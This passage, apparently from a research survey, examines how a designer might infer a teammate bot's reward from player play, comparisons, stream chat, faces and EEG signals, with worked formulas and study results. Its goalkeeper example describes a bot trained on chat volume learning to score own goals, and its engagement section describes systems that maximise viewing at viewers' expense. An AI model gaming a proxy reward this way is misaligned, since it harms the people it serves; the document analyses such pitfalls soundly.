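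In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) address incomplete recordings by looking for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. They have medicine in mind, where a doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the patient's records. The designer could use the same method to find moments when players seem to have known more than the log contains. It can't establish that they did, because changing the record enough will also make a mistake look sensible.

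### Goals that come from the game

Even a correct account of a player's goals may reflect the game's rules more than what the player cares about. A chess player usually captures a queen because it helps win the game. Most actions in a team shooter also follow from the rules for winning, so a reward inferred from them will mostly reproduce a score that the designer already has.

The rules can be useful, however, because a score gives the researcher something to measure other values against. Suppose reviving an injured teammate earns one point in one game mode and nothing in another. A player does it 90% of the time when it earns the point and 75% of the time when it doesn't. If v is what a revival is worth to the player apart from the score, then

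β · (v + 1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

β · v = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Subtracting gives β ≈ 1.10, so v is about 1, meaning the player values helping about as much as one point. This determines both the strength and the direction of the preference, which the route example could not do. But it assumes that the player wants points and values each at face value, so it fails for someone who is ignoring the score.

Many players sometimes jump off a cliff to see what happens, or finish a story as a merciful knight and then start again as a tyrant. If a player spares every prisoner in one game and none in the next, a model fitted to both games will represent the player as indifferent to prisoners, even though the player may have cared a good deal about staying in character both times.

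Harm in a game is also often fictional. When a player robs a shopkeeper in a single-player game, nobody loses real money, and the player can undo the theft by reloading a saved game. The recording fits a player who doesn't mind stealing just as well as one who strongly objects to it but knows the theft isn't real. Skalse and Abate's results don't guarantee that a reward learned where actions can be undone will carry over to a world where they can't.

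A study that used moral choices in games to learn about players' values elsewhere would also need to measure their behavior outside the game, such as how honest they are with real money. A strong correlation would show that players who steal less than others in the game also tend to be more honest elsewhere, but someone who robs half the shops in a game might still never rob a real one.

The designer's archive is better evidence in this respect because the teammates in it were real people, so a player who abandoned one really harmed someone by spoiling their match. Players may still treat strangers online differently from people they know.

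A bot's aims can also differ from the player's over who should score. Suppose a player always takes the winning shot when there is a chance. The recordings fit both a wish for the team to score and a wish to be the one who scores. A bot that adopts the second wish will take the shot itself, which a player who wants to be the scorer would hate in a teammate. The archive can help separate the two wishes if it includes moments when a teammate was better placed to shoot. The designer still has to define the reward in terms of who scored, because a reward that counts only the team's goals is the same whoever scores.

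### Biases that make play more revealing

Simulated people who make systematic errors can be easier to learn from than those who make none. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) programmed artificial people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, then tried to infer each one's reward from its behaviour. In small random environments, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect behaviour did, provided the researchers used the right model of the bias.

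Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how strongly they favored speed. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so the method typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward strongly favored speed, and the typical probability rose to about 50%. A novice in the designer's archive who rushes at the nearest prize may similarly reveal a preference that an expert's sensible route hides.

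When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than their initial guess. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, a short-sighted person went for the small reward without considering the large one. Inference with the noisy model therefore gave the small reward nearly the same value as the large one.

Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often beat the noisy model, so the designer may not need a perfect theory of each player. But Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward, so their finding is untested on real players. Learning the biases from data is also difficult. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into considerable practical problems.

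### Combining different kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues use a model called reward-rational choice to interpret demonstrations and comparisons, as well as actions such as pushing a robot away or switching it off. A player who removes a bot from the team has made the same kind of choice. To score a candidate reward, the researcher calculates the probability of each choice under that reward and multiplies the probabilities, so a reward scores well only if it explains all of the evidence.

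Skalse and colleagues give a framework for predicting when a second source of data will reduce uncertainty about the player's preferences. A second source helps if it rules out rewards that the first leaves open, which is more useful than having more of the same data.

Sources can also disagree. Suppose the route player watches clips of both routes and picks the direct one as more enjoyable 70% of the time. If the researcher assumes β = 1 for both play and clips and weights them equally, the best single fit is a 55% preference for the scenic route, a value difference of only 0.20. This fit implies that the player is nearly indifferent, but a habit the player doesn't enjoy is the more likely explanation. To reach that explanation, the researcher has to decide that the answers about the clips are more trustworthy than the play, and can then use reward-rational choice to express that decision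 formally.

### Asking the player

Asking players directly avoids guessing their goals from button presses, but interpreting their answers also requires a model of how they choose. Most methods assume that a person comparing two clips prefers the one with more total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which people judge how good the decisions were. The two judgments can conflict. If a teammate sensibly tries to revive someone and a stray grenade kills them both, the decision was good but the result was bad. A researcher who expects the player to judge results will conclude that attempting revivals is bad.

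Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could bring people's answers closer to the model an algorithm assumed, without changing what those people valued. Showing participants the relevant totals worked well, but it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training participants to judge in a particular way also worked well, but on a new task their answers did not fit one of the two models, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant only for some models and settings.

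The paper also cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought was right. Players who know their answers will shape a teammate bot may do the same. The designer could ask separately which match a player enjoyed more and which teammate made better decisions, and fit each set of answers with a model suited to that question.

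## Can the reactions of a stream's audience serve as feedback?

Asking players for feedback takes up their time, but the audience of a live stream reacts without being asked. If some of the designer's players broadcast their matches on Twitch, the largest streaming site for games, the recordings include the game video, the player's spoken commentary and often their face, viewers' chat messages, and viewers' payments. Viewers also share short clips, each of which keeps the chat from that part of the stream, according to a post on Twitch's blog (Sagalovsky, 2017). Twitch may also train generative AI on this material, under a setting that TweakTown reports is on by default.

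Viewers' reactions are timestamped, so researchers can match them to the game. *Moment-to-moment Engagement Prediction through the Eyes of the Observer* (Melhart, Gravina and Yannakakis, 2020) combined the chat of five *PUBG* streamers with the game's logs. The resulting data covered 119,345 events, such as kills and injuries, each with a count of the messages that followed.

Some messages are requests rather than reactions. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), a study of fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama, separates paid messages that respond to the show from those meant to steer it. One viewer paid to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, which started a new segment about viewers' birthdays. A reward model that treated every payment as approval would misclassify that request.

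### Turning reactions into a reward

The designer could turn chat into a reward in four steps:

1. Find the events in a match, such as a save or a death.
2. Attach to each event the messages sent shortly afterwards, allowing for the delay.
3. Score each message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and take the average.
4. Train a network to predict that average from the screen, because the bot will practise in thousands of matches that nobody watches.

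In symbols, the target for an event at time t is

y_t = (1/n) · Σ s(m)

where s(m) is the score of message m, and the sum covers the n messages sent between t + d and t + d + w. Here d is the delay and w is the length of the window. If eight viewers praise a save and two complain, y_t is 0.6. MineCLIP used narration to learn what words look like in a game, but this method would use words as judgments of the play.

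The delay between an event in the game and viewers' reactions to it is hard to estimate, because viewers see the picture late and then need time to type. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which viewers controlled a game by typing commands, they had to act on a picture about 30 seconds old, according to *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018). If a bot makes a clever pass and then falls off a ledge ten seconds later, training could easily penalize the pass and reward the fall.

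Scoring the messages is harder still. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) sampled two channels and found that messages in one were typically no more than five words long. Viewers also use emotes, small pictures whose meanings regulars know, and over 80% of the emotes in the sample were specific to a channel. An early method from the University of Würzburg looked up a sentiment score for each word and emote and averaged the scores. *FeelsGoodMan* (2021) reports that this project labelled 100 common emotes and 2,000 messages, and that there was almost no other labelled data. Companies are now building such tools for other purposes, including one that sorts chat into positive, neutral and negative for advertisers (Murko, *Amazon Ads deploys AI to uncover real-time sentiment in Twitch campaigns*, 2026).

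A general-purpose model may be a useful starting point for the last step. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) tested such models on ranking successive frames of shooter games by how engaging viewers found them, and reports that this is feasible, particularly for popular games.

### Predicting highlights from chat

The best evidence that chat contains usable information comes from *Video Highlight Prediction Using Audience Chat Reactions* by Fu, Lee and colleagues (2017). They collected 321 videos of professional *League of Legends* matches from North American and Taiwanese channels, averaging about 7,500 chat messages each. They located one YouTube channel's highlights of these matches in the full videos, then trained networks to predict which frames the channel had included.

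The predictions were evaluated by F-score, which combines precision (the share of chosen frames that were highlights) and recall (the share of highlight frames that the network found). A perfect score is 100.

| Data the network used | North America | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 43.2 | 39.7 |
| Video | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| Chat and video | 74.7 | 70.0 |

In an earlier test, a network that marked nearly every frame scored about 20, so chat does carry information. But video alone did much better, and adding chat to it helped only a little. The results also depended heavily on the delay. In development tests, the score was 41.5 with chat from the seven seconds after each frame, but below 30 with six or eight seconds. This uneven pattern suggests the choice of seven seconds may have been partly luck.

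A highlight is a moment that an editor found exciting. It can include one team's worst mistake of the season, so a designer who could predict highlights perfectly would still not know which play people approved of.

### Learning from faces

Facial expressions may reflect approval more closely. Earlier systems gave expressions fixed values, such as 1 for happiness and −1 for sadness, according to the survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024). But people also smile when they are frustrated. Cui, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a network to interpret reactions, using cases where the reward was known (*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2020).

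Seventeen people watched an agent drive a bus around a grid. The agent gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the agent's points, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A network learned to predict which of the three rewards the agent had just received from the observers' head movements and facial muscles. It used footage from before and after each event and had no access to the game itself.

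People found the same task difficult. Six of the researchers watched the faces, with the game's objects disguised, and tried to rank the objects by reward. On average they did about as well as someone who orders 60% of pairs correctly (guessing gives 50%), and only one clearly beat chance. The network also did better than chance on recordings it had not trained on.

In a live test with ten new observers, the agent used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. It earned more reward than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it finished with a reward estimate that led to the best behaviour. Cui and colleagues then adapted the network to rank eight attempts by a robot at sorting cans. The ranking based on average scores from 14 observers had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one.

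These results are encouraging for such a difficult signal, but the task was small. The agent only had to choose among six possible rankings of three objects, and the researchers gave the observers a financial reason to care about the points. A stream's viewers have no such incentive, and some may hope the bot fails. The observers also sat in a quiet room watching only the agent. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know an agent adapts to their reactions may fake them, and a large online audience would probably do so for fun.

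### Has anyone trained an agent on a live audience?

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent's policy on the spontaneous reactions of a live stream's audience. The closest experiment is Twitch Plays Robotics, which asked viewers to vote. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, streamed simulated robots around the clock for 31 days. Viewers proposed commands such as "jump", then typed whether the robot had obeyed and whether they liked it. The 550 participants gave 17,229 votes.

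The software changed the robots through a form of artificial evolution. It repeatedly picked two robots and compared the votes they had received. If one was both more popular and more obedient, without having had more turns on screen, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other. Yet the robots did not learn to obey more of the commands. Mahoor and colleagues mainly blame the method, since a robot that had evolved to obey one command was likely to be replaced under the next.

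The votes did contain information, because for seven of eight types of robot, a network predicted the real votes on "move" and "stop" better than randomly shuffled ones. Successive robots had different colours, and viewers named the colour in each vote, but the delay could still lead someone to vote for the wrong robot.

Two other projects used more natural reactions, though not from an audience. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) trained agents in a racing game with rewards based on recordings of people's arousal (how stirred up they were). The agents explored and performed better, but arousal doesn't distinguish delight from fear. OpenClaw-RL, a 2026 method, trains AI agents on what users say next (The Decoder, *openclaw rl trains ai agents simply by talking*). A user who repeats a question is probably dissatisfied, and one who says the agent should have checked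 a file first also explains what to change. For the designer, the closest equivalent is what human teammates say to the bot during a match. There would be fewer messages than on a stream, but they would come from the people the bot is meant to please.

### A brilliant save and a ridiculous failure

Suppose viewers of a football game usually send ten messages every seven seconds. A goalkeeper bot makes a brilliant save, and they send sixty. Later it throws the ball into its own net, and they send sixty again. A reward based on the number of messages would be the same for both moments. Training would then favour own goals, because the bot can score one whenever it has the ball, while a brilliant save takes skill and a good shot from an opponent.

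The number of messages mostly reflects surprise. *Game-MUG* (2024) counted emotes in 30-second windows of esports matches and found that they rose at dramatic turning points. This pattern is unreliable, however. Melhart and colleagues saw *PUBG* viewers go quiet during fast action and chat more when little was happening, so they treated a low message rate as a sign of high engagement. Their networks predicted whether the rate would be high or low with up to 80% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that chat depends on gameplay, but the researchers had not yet checked whether quiet viewers were more absorbed.

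Viewers are often ironic, so scoring their messages as positive or negative can fail to separate a save from an own goal. Many would greet an own goal with "what a save!", and a method that averages the sentiment of the words would count that as praise. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) notes that writers sometimes add an emote to show that they mean the opposite. On Twitch, that emote may make sense only to a channel's regulars. Even if a method detected all the irony, sincere praise could still be misleading, because viewers may love watching a goalkeeper they would never want on their team.

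Viewers also copy one another. Mahoor and colleagues saw this in viewers' votes, and a popular joke can fill a chat window in seconds. If every pair of messages has a correlation of ρ, then n messages carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand messages carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Most viewers say nothing; in the matches that Fu and colleagues collected, only about 10% of them typed in chat. There is also little data on any one person's taste, since most chatters in the three streams studied in *Analyzing Pokémon and Mario Streamers' Twitch Chat with LLM-based User Embeddings* (2024) sent no more than ten messages.

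The player's own reactions may be partly a performance. *Audience and Streamer Participation at Scale on Twitch* (2020) describes how streamers glance between the game and the chat, choose which messages to respond to, and try to make clear what they are responding to. A camera may therefore record a streamer laughing at a viewer's joke just as a teammate dies in the game. A streamer may also charge into a hopeless fight because viewers asked for it, which makes the button presses weaker evidence of how the streamer likes to play.

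### Engagement and what people say they want

The designer might avoid interpreting messages and reward the bot for keeping people watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how that can go wrong even for a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

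Their model splits a person into an impulsive part and a thoughtful part. Suppose someone is watching short gaming clips. After each clip, there is a probability q that the thoughtful part still wants more. There is also a probability p that the clip draws the person straight into the next one, whatever the thoughtful part wants. A clip is worth v while the person still wants more and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is always worth 1. In the simplest version of the model, this gives

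average clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula comes from the clips watched after the person has had enough. The table uses made-up values, with v = 1.5.

| Clips | q | p | Average watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
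| Hardest to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | −4 |

Viewing time is the same whether the clips are made more satisfying, which helps the viewer, or harder to stop watching, which does harm. In the last row, a viewer who foresees the result would not watch at all. Viewing time could therefore rise steadily as the clips become harder to stop watching, then suddenly collapse.

The model gives no estimate of how often this happens, but there are measurements from social media. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicts what people will engage with, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, people rated the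 algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political posts. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Engagement was thus a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political posts.

The type of engagement matters too. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people said they held with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for posts they shared and 0.25 for posts they liked, but −0.07 for posts they replied to. Among Republicans, the figures were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. The engagement data came from only 149 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still,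 if streams work the same way, a clip that a viewer chose to share may be better evidence of their values than a message typed on impulse.

### Choosing moments for human judges

Reactions can be useful even if they aren't used as a reward. The designer could stream matches that include the bot, use bursts of chat to find moments worth examining, and ask people to compare clips of those moments. *Towards Extracting Highlights From Recorded Live Videos* (2019) describes a similar way of finding highlights. The method looks for bursts of short messages, since viewers write longer ones when discussing something else, and then estimates how much earlier the event began. It also has to account for advertising bots that post many messages at once.

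In development tests by Fu and colleagues, highlights made up about a tenth of all frames but 35% of the frames that the chat network picked out. This suggests that judges would see about three times as many highlights as in a random selection. They would decide for themselves whether each one showed good or bad play, so irony in the chat would matter much less.

The chat network also missed about half of the highlight frames, and a good teammate's best moments may never become highlights. Viewers rarely comment when a bot waits for a slower player or leaves a health pack for someone who needs it. If judges saw only the moments that excited viewers in the chat, the reward model would learn little about this behaviour. The designer should therefore also include randomly chosen clips and have the bot's teammates judge some of them.

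## Can brain signals serve as a reward?

The brain responds to a mistake within about half a second, even if the person says nothing. A stream's viewers take much longer to type a message. If a few players wore electrodes while watching the designer's bot, the designer could in principle get feedback on every action without asking them anything. Researchers have worked on this idea since at least 2010, mostly with robots and very simple games.

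### What the electrodes pick up

EEG measures small voltage changes at the scalp, which come from large groups of neurons active at the same moment. The equipment can take a thousand or more readings a second, so it shows the timing of a response well. Blinks, muscle movements and mains electricity also produce voltages, which researchers have to filter out.

A single error-related potential is hard to see in this noise, so researchers compare the average recording after errors with the average after correct actions. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* describes a difference that typically dips about 200 milliseconds after the error, rises at about 300 and dips again at about 400, mainly over the front and middle of the scalp. But a review by Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based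 Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found different peaks even in similar tasks.

People produce the response when they make a mistake themselves, when feedback shows that they chose badly, when a machine disobeys a command, and when they watch someone or something else make a mistake. The designer would mostly rely on responses from people who are watching. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) concluded in *Errare machinale est*, from more than a decade of research, that a decoder can detect the response after a single action. However, the decoder is often wrong.

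### Training a decoder

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, collected the data for each person's decoder in about 20 minutes:

1. The person watched a simulated robot move at random around a room with a marked goal. It took one action every 1.5 seconds, so that the responses to different actions didn't overlap.
2. Software worked out the best action at each step, using the shortest route to the goal, and marked any other action as an error.
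3. The researchers filtered the EEG and cut out the 0.8 seconds after each of about 600 actions.
4. A small neural network learned to predict from each of these extracts whether the action had been an error.

The decoders were right 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person.

Nobody asked the viewers what they thought of the robot's actions, and a detour counted as a mistake even if the viewer enjoyed it. A teammate bot has no shortest route to compare with, so the designer would have to stage obvious mistakes, such as walking into a wall, and hope that the decoder also detected subtler failings.

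The evidence on whether decoders carry over in this way is mixed. In Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, eleven people pressed an arrow key to match a target on a screen. Then either a cursor moved or a small humanoid robot turned its head, sometimes in the wrong direction. Decoders were right 90.6% of the time for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot, with an otherwise identical procedure. Decoders trained on one and used on the other did significantly worse, and Ehrlich and Cheng advise against reusing them without recalibration.

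Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had more success with simple grid games in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*. They measured how often a decoder rated a randomly chosen error as more likely to be a mistake than a randomly chosen correct action, so guessing would score 0.5. On a maze game, a decoder trained on the maze itself scored 0.89, one trained on a game of catching a falling egg scored 0.81, and one trained on moving a cursor left or right scored 0.69. The designer might therefore calibrate the decoder on a simple game where the right move is obvious, but a team shooter differs from such a game far more than a maze does.

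Calibration can also work without labelled errors if the person's goal is one of a few known options. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment by Iturrate and colleagues in which eight people watched a cursor move on a 25-square grid. For each square, the software worked out which moves would have been errors if that square were the target, then favoured the squares that best fitted the brain responses. The cursor reached an average of 6.9 correct targets, compared with 4.0 in simulations of the usual procedure, but it also reached 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 0.1. Listing everything players might want from a teammate would be much harder.

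### From a probability to a reward

A decoder gives a probability p that the viewer noticed an error. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combine it with the task's own reward:

r_total = r_env + α · (0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the task reward, such as points for reaching a goal, and α is the weight given to the brain signal. With α = 0.3, an action with p = 0.9 lowers the agent's reward by 0.12, and one with p = 0.2 raises it by 0.09. At p = 0.5 the decoder rates both outcomes as equally likely, so the brain signal adds nothing. The brain signal can score every action, even when the task reward arrives only at the end of an attempt.

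Decoder mistakes shrink the difference in reward between good and bad actions. Suppose the decoder outputs only 1 or 0 for p, and classifies both errors and correct actions correctly with probability c. Before multiplication by α, the average reward is c − 0.5 for a correct action and 0.5 − c for an error, a gap of 2c − 1. The gap is 1 with a perfect decoder, 0.5 at 75% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%.

An agent can make up for this by averaging over repetitions. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each action needs about

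n = 8c(1 − c) / (2c − 1)²

independent readings. That is 6 readings at 75% accuracy, 48 at 60% and 137 at 56%. Small losses of accuracy are therefore expensive, especially when a person can watch for only half an hour.

### From cursors to robots

In an early experiment by Ricardo Chavarriaga and colleagues, three people watched a cursor move towards or away from a target. A decoder of their brain signals was right 76% of the time, and a program later learned the correct moves from the recordings in about 40 trials. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010) proposed using the EEG of someone watching a robot as the robot's reward. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, two people watched a virtual robot that could reach for any of five positions. The robot earned 1 if the decoder found no error, and lost 0.5 for a small error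 and 1 for a large one.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, extended the method to twelve people watching live. They taught a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one to reach targets. The arms moved among 13 positions. In both experiments the reward came from the EEG alone, so the person's brain responses determined where the device went. The choices were very limited, but this is closer to learning what someone wants than most later work, in which researchers fixed the goal and used the EEG to help the device reach it sooner.

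In 2017, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used error signals from the brain to correct a robot arm's choices as it sorted objects into two bins. With only two bins, learning that one is wrong identifies the other. Akinola and colleagues point out that systems that correct a robot this way don't teach it a skill it can use when nobody is watching. In Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, seven people made gestures at a simulated robot, which learned what each gesture meant from their brain responses. The decoder averaged 91% accuracy across errors and correct actions, and the researchers then tried the method on a real robot.

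By 2020, researchers were trying to use less of people's time. Xu and colleagues recorded five people as they watched an agent play the maze game. Scoring every action during training took about 2,070 brain readings per person on average. At 1.5 seconds each, these would take 52 minutes, but the sessions lasted less than 15, so the researchers presumably reused recorded responses. In their preferred method, people watched 20 games before training began, and a model learned a reward from their responses. This took about 506 readings, 76% fewer. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as one without brain feedback.

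The researchers also argue that EEG is more accurate than asking people to press a key. They had online workers label the moves of a maze agent as right or wrong. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, workers labelled 74% of correct moves accurately but only 53% of wrong ones. These figures exclude inattentive workers. The comparison gives EEG an advantage, because anonymous workers at home may try less hard than volunteers in a laboratory, and most workers wanted 1.5 to 3 seconds or longer per move. The result doesn't show that EEG would beat an unhurried choice between two clips.

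Akinola and colleagues used a harder task and live EEG. Seven people watched a simulated robot drive around obstacles to a goal for 25 minutes each, giving about 1,000 EEG readings. A network learned from these readings which actions the viewers seemed to accept. The robot followed this network in 80% of its early attempts, and that share fell to zero by halfway through training. The robot's reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision, so the EEG helped it find the goal but was never part of the reward. The researchers chose this design partly because a person would otherwise have to watch throughout training, and partly so that errors in decoding the EEG would not limit the robot's final performance.

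It worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, and failed for the two at 56% and 57%. The formula above may explain the difference. At 56% accuracy, 1,000 readings would be enough to judge only about seven actions separately, although a network can do better by treating similar situations alike. Without EEG, the robot struggled to learn the task. However, the goal never moved, and the starting points all lay within a 20-centimetre square.

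### Replaying old brain recordings

Two 2025 studies from Korea University used a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. In Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the arm never learned the task from a sparse reward that covered only success and collisions. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts when the researchers added EEG feedback, and in 54% with a detailed reward they wrote by hand.

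Kim, Shin and Jang followed this in November with a similar task and different values of α:

| Reward | Success rate (± spread) | Mean collisions (± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

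A moderate weight seems to help and a large one seems to hurt, but the spreads are larger than any of the differences. If the spreads describe independent runs, it would take about 60 runs per setting for the improvement from 0.22 to 0.37 to reach twice its standard error. The best weight also differed between the two studies. In the July study it was 0.7, the highest value tried. The weights are not directly comparable, because that study used 1 − p for the brain signal instead of 0.5 − p. Still, the designer couldn't simply copy a value of α from either study.

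Both studies replayed existing EEG recordings of twelve people from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment. Those people had watched a robot turn its head after a key press, and never saw the arm. Kim, Shin and Jang describe feeding the recorded responses to the decoder in sequence, but don't explain how they matched these responses with the arm's actions. If a program picked "error" recordings whenever the arm made a mistake, the program determined what counted as a mistake, and the recordings only added realistic noise. The studies can show how an agent copes with an unreliable signal, but they are not evidence that it learned what those people wanted.

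Prerecorded data can avoid this problem. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up a cube. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp and responds more slowly than EEG. A new robot learned from the same movements, so each brain response corresponded to the action it was used to score.

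Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it to the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring sped up learning. This benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the brain data were responsible for it. The results also show that the formula with α is only one way to use a brain signal, and perhaps not the best.

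### Predicting the response from the picture

A bot may need millions of practice steps, too many for a person to watch. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the brain response from the scene, so they needed no further EEG recordings to train the driving agent. This resembles training a reward model on comparisons, with brain responses in place of people's choices.

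The researchers analysed data from 20 people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that sometimes braked without warning. Unlike the viewers in most of the earlier experiments, these people were in control. The researchers measured the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event, which tends to be larger when the event is unexpected or demands effort. They split the braking events into two equal groups, one with stronger responses and one with weaker ones. The network predicted the right group from the images 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

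The driving agent then lost up to one point at each step, depending on the network's estimated probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one for nearly stopping, and earned a reward for keeping a good distance. The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine distance covered with a penalty for collisions.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
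|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the brain signal | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Behaviour cloning | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward learned from comparisons of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward with the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

For braking, agents trained with the signal do much better than agents trained by reinforcement learning without it. Their lead over agents trained on comparisons is much less certain, since each figure comes from only five trained agents. Three people spent about ten hours making the comparisons.

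The network's only input is the picture, so it may just have learned to recognise a car braking close ahead. Zhuang and colleagues did not test a network trained directly to detect that hazard, without brain data, and such a network might have worked as well. Their predictor also works only for the type of scene it was trained on. For a game with many maps and situations, the designer would have to record many more brain responses.

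### When most alarms are false

Suppose the designer's bot makes 1,000 moves, of which 10% are mistakes, and the decoder is right 75% of the time on both mistakes and good moves. It flags 75 of the 100 mistakes, but also 225 of the 900 good moves, so only 75 of its 300 alarms, or 25%, are true. This share falls as the bot improves. If only 2% of moves are mistakes, about 6% of alarms are true.

The designer could have nine people watch and go with the majority. If their readings are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. It flags 95 of the mistakes and 44 of the good moves, so about 68% of the moves it flags are mistakes.

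The readings won't be independent if some good moves look wrong to everyone. For example, a bot may turn back because it has heard an enemy that the viewers haven't noticed. Suppose 90 of the 900 good moves are like this, and each viewer's reading flags them 75% of the time. The decoder's overall accuracy stays at 75% if it flags the other 810 good moves about 19% of the time. A majority of nine viewers then flags about 86 of the misleading moves and 14 of the other good ones, so only 49% of the flagged moves are real mistakes. With an unlimited number of viewers, that share would still be no higher than 53%, because the majority would flag all 90 misleading moves along with the 100 real mistakes.

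Xu and colleagues found signs of such shared errors in the maze game. In data from twelve people, the decoder's accuracy for each person varied across wrong moves, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If this variation were only chance, averaging over the twelve people should have reduced it to about 0.08, but it was still 0.13. Some wrong moves were apparently harder to detect from everyone's responses. Adding viewers would not fix this, so the designer should also vary the situations and ask people about a sample of the alarms.

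### Surprise, error or disapproval?

Even a perfect decoder would leave open what the response means. Cheng and Ehrlich describe their method as detecting behaviour that a person perceives as inappropriate, unexpected or erroneous. For a teammate bot these can come apart:

| What the bot does | Is it surprising? | Is it a mistake? | Do teammates mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a save nobody expected | Yes | No | No |
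| Blocks a doorway for the tenth time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the last health pack because that helps the team win | Perhaps | No | Some do |

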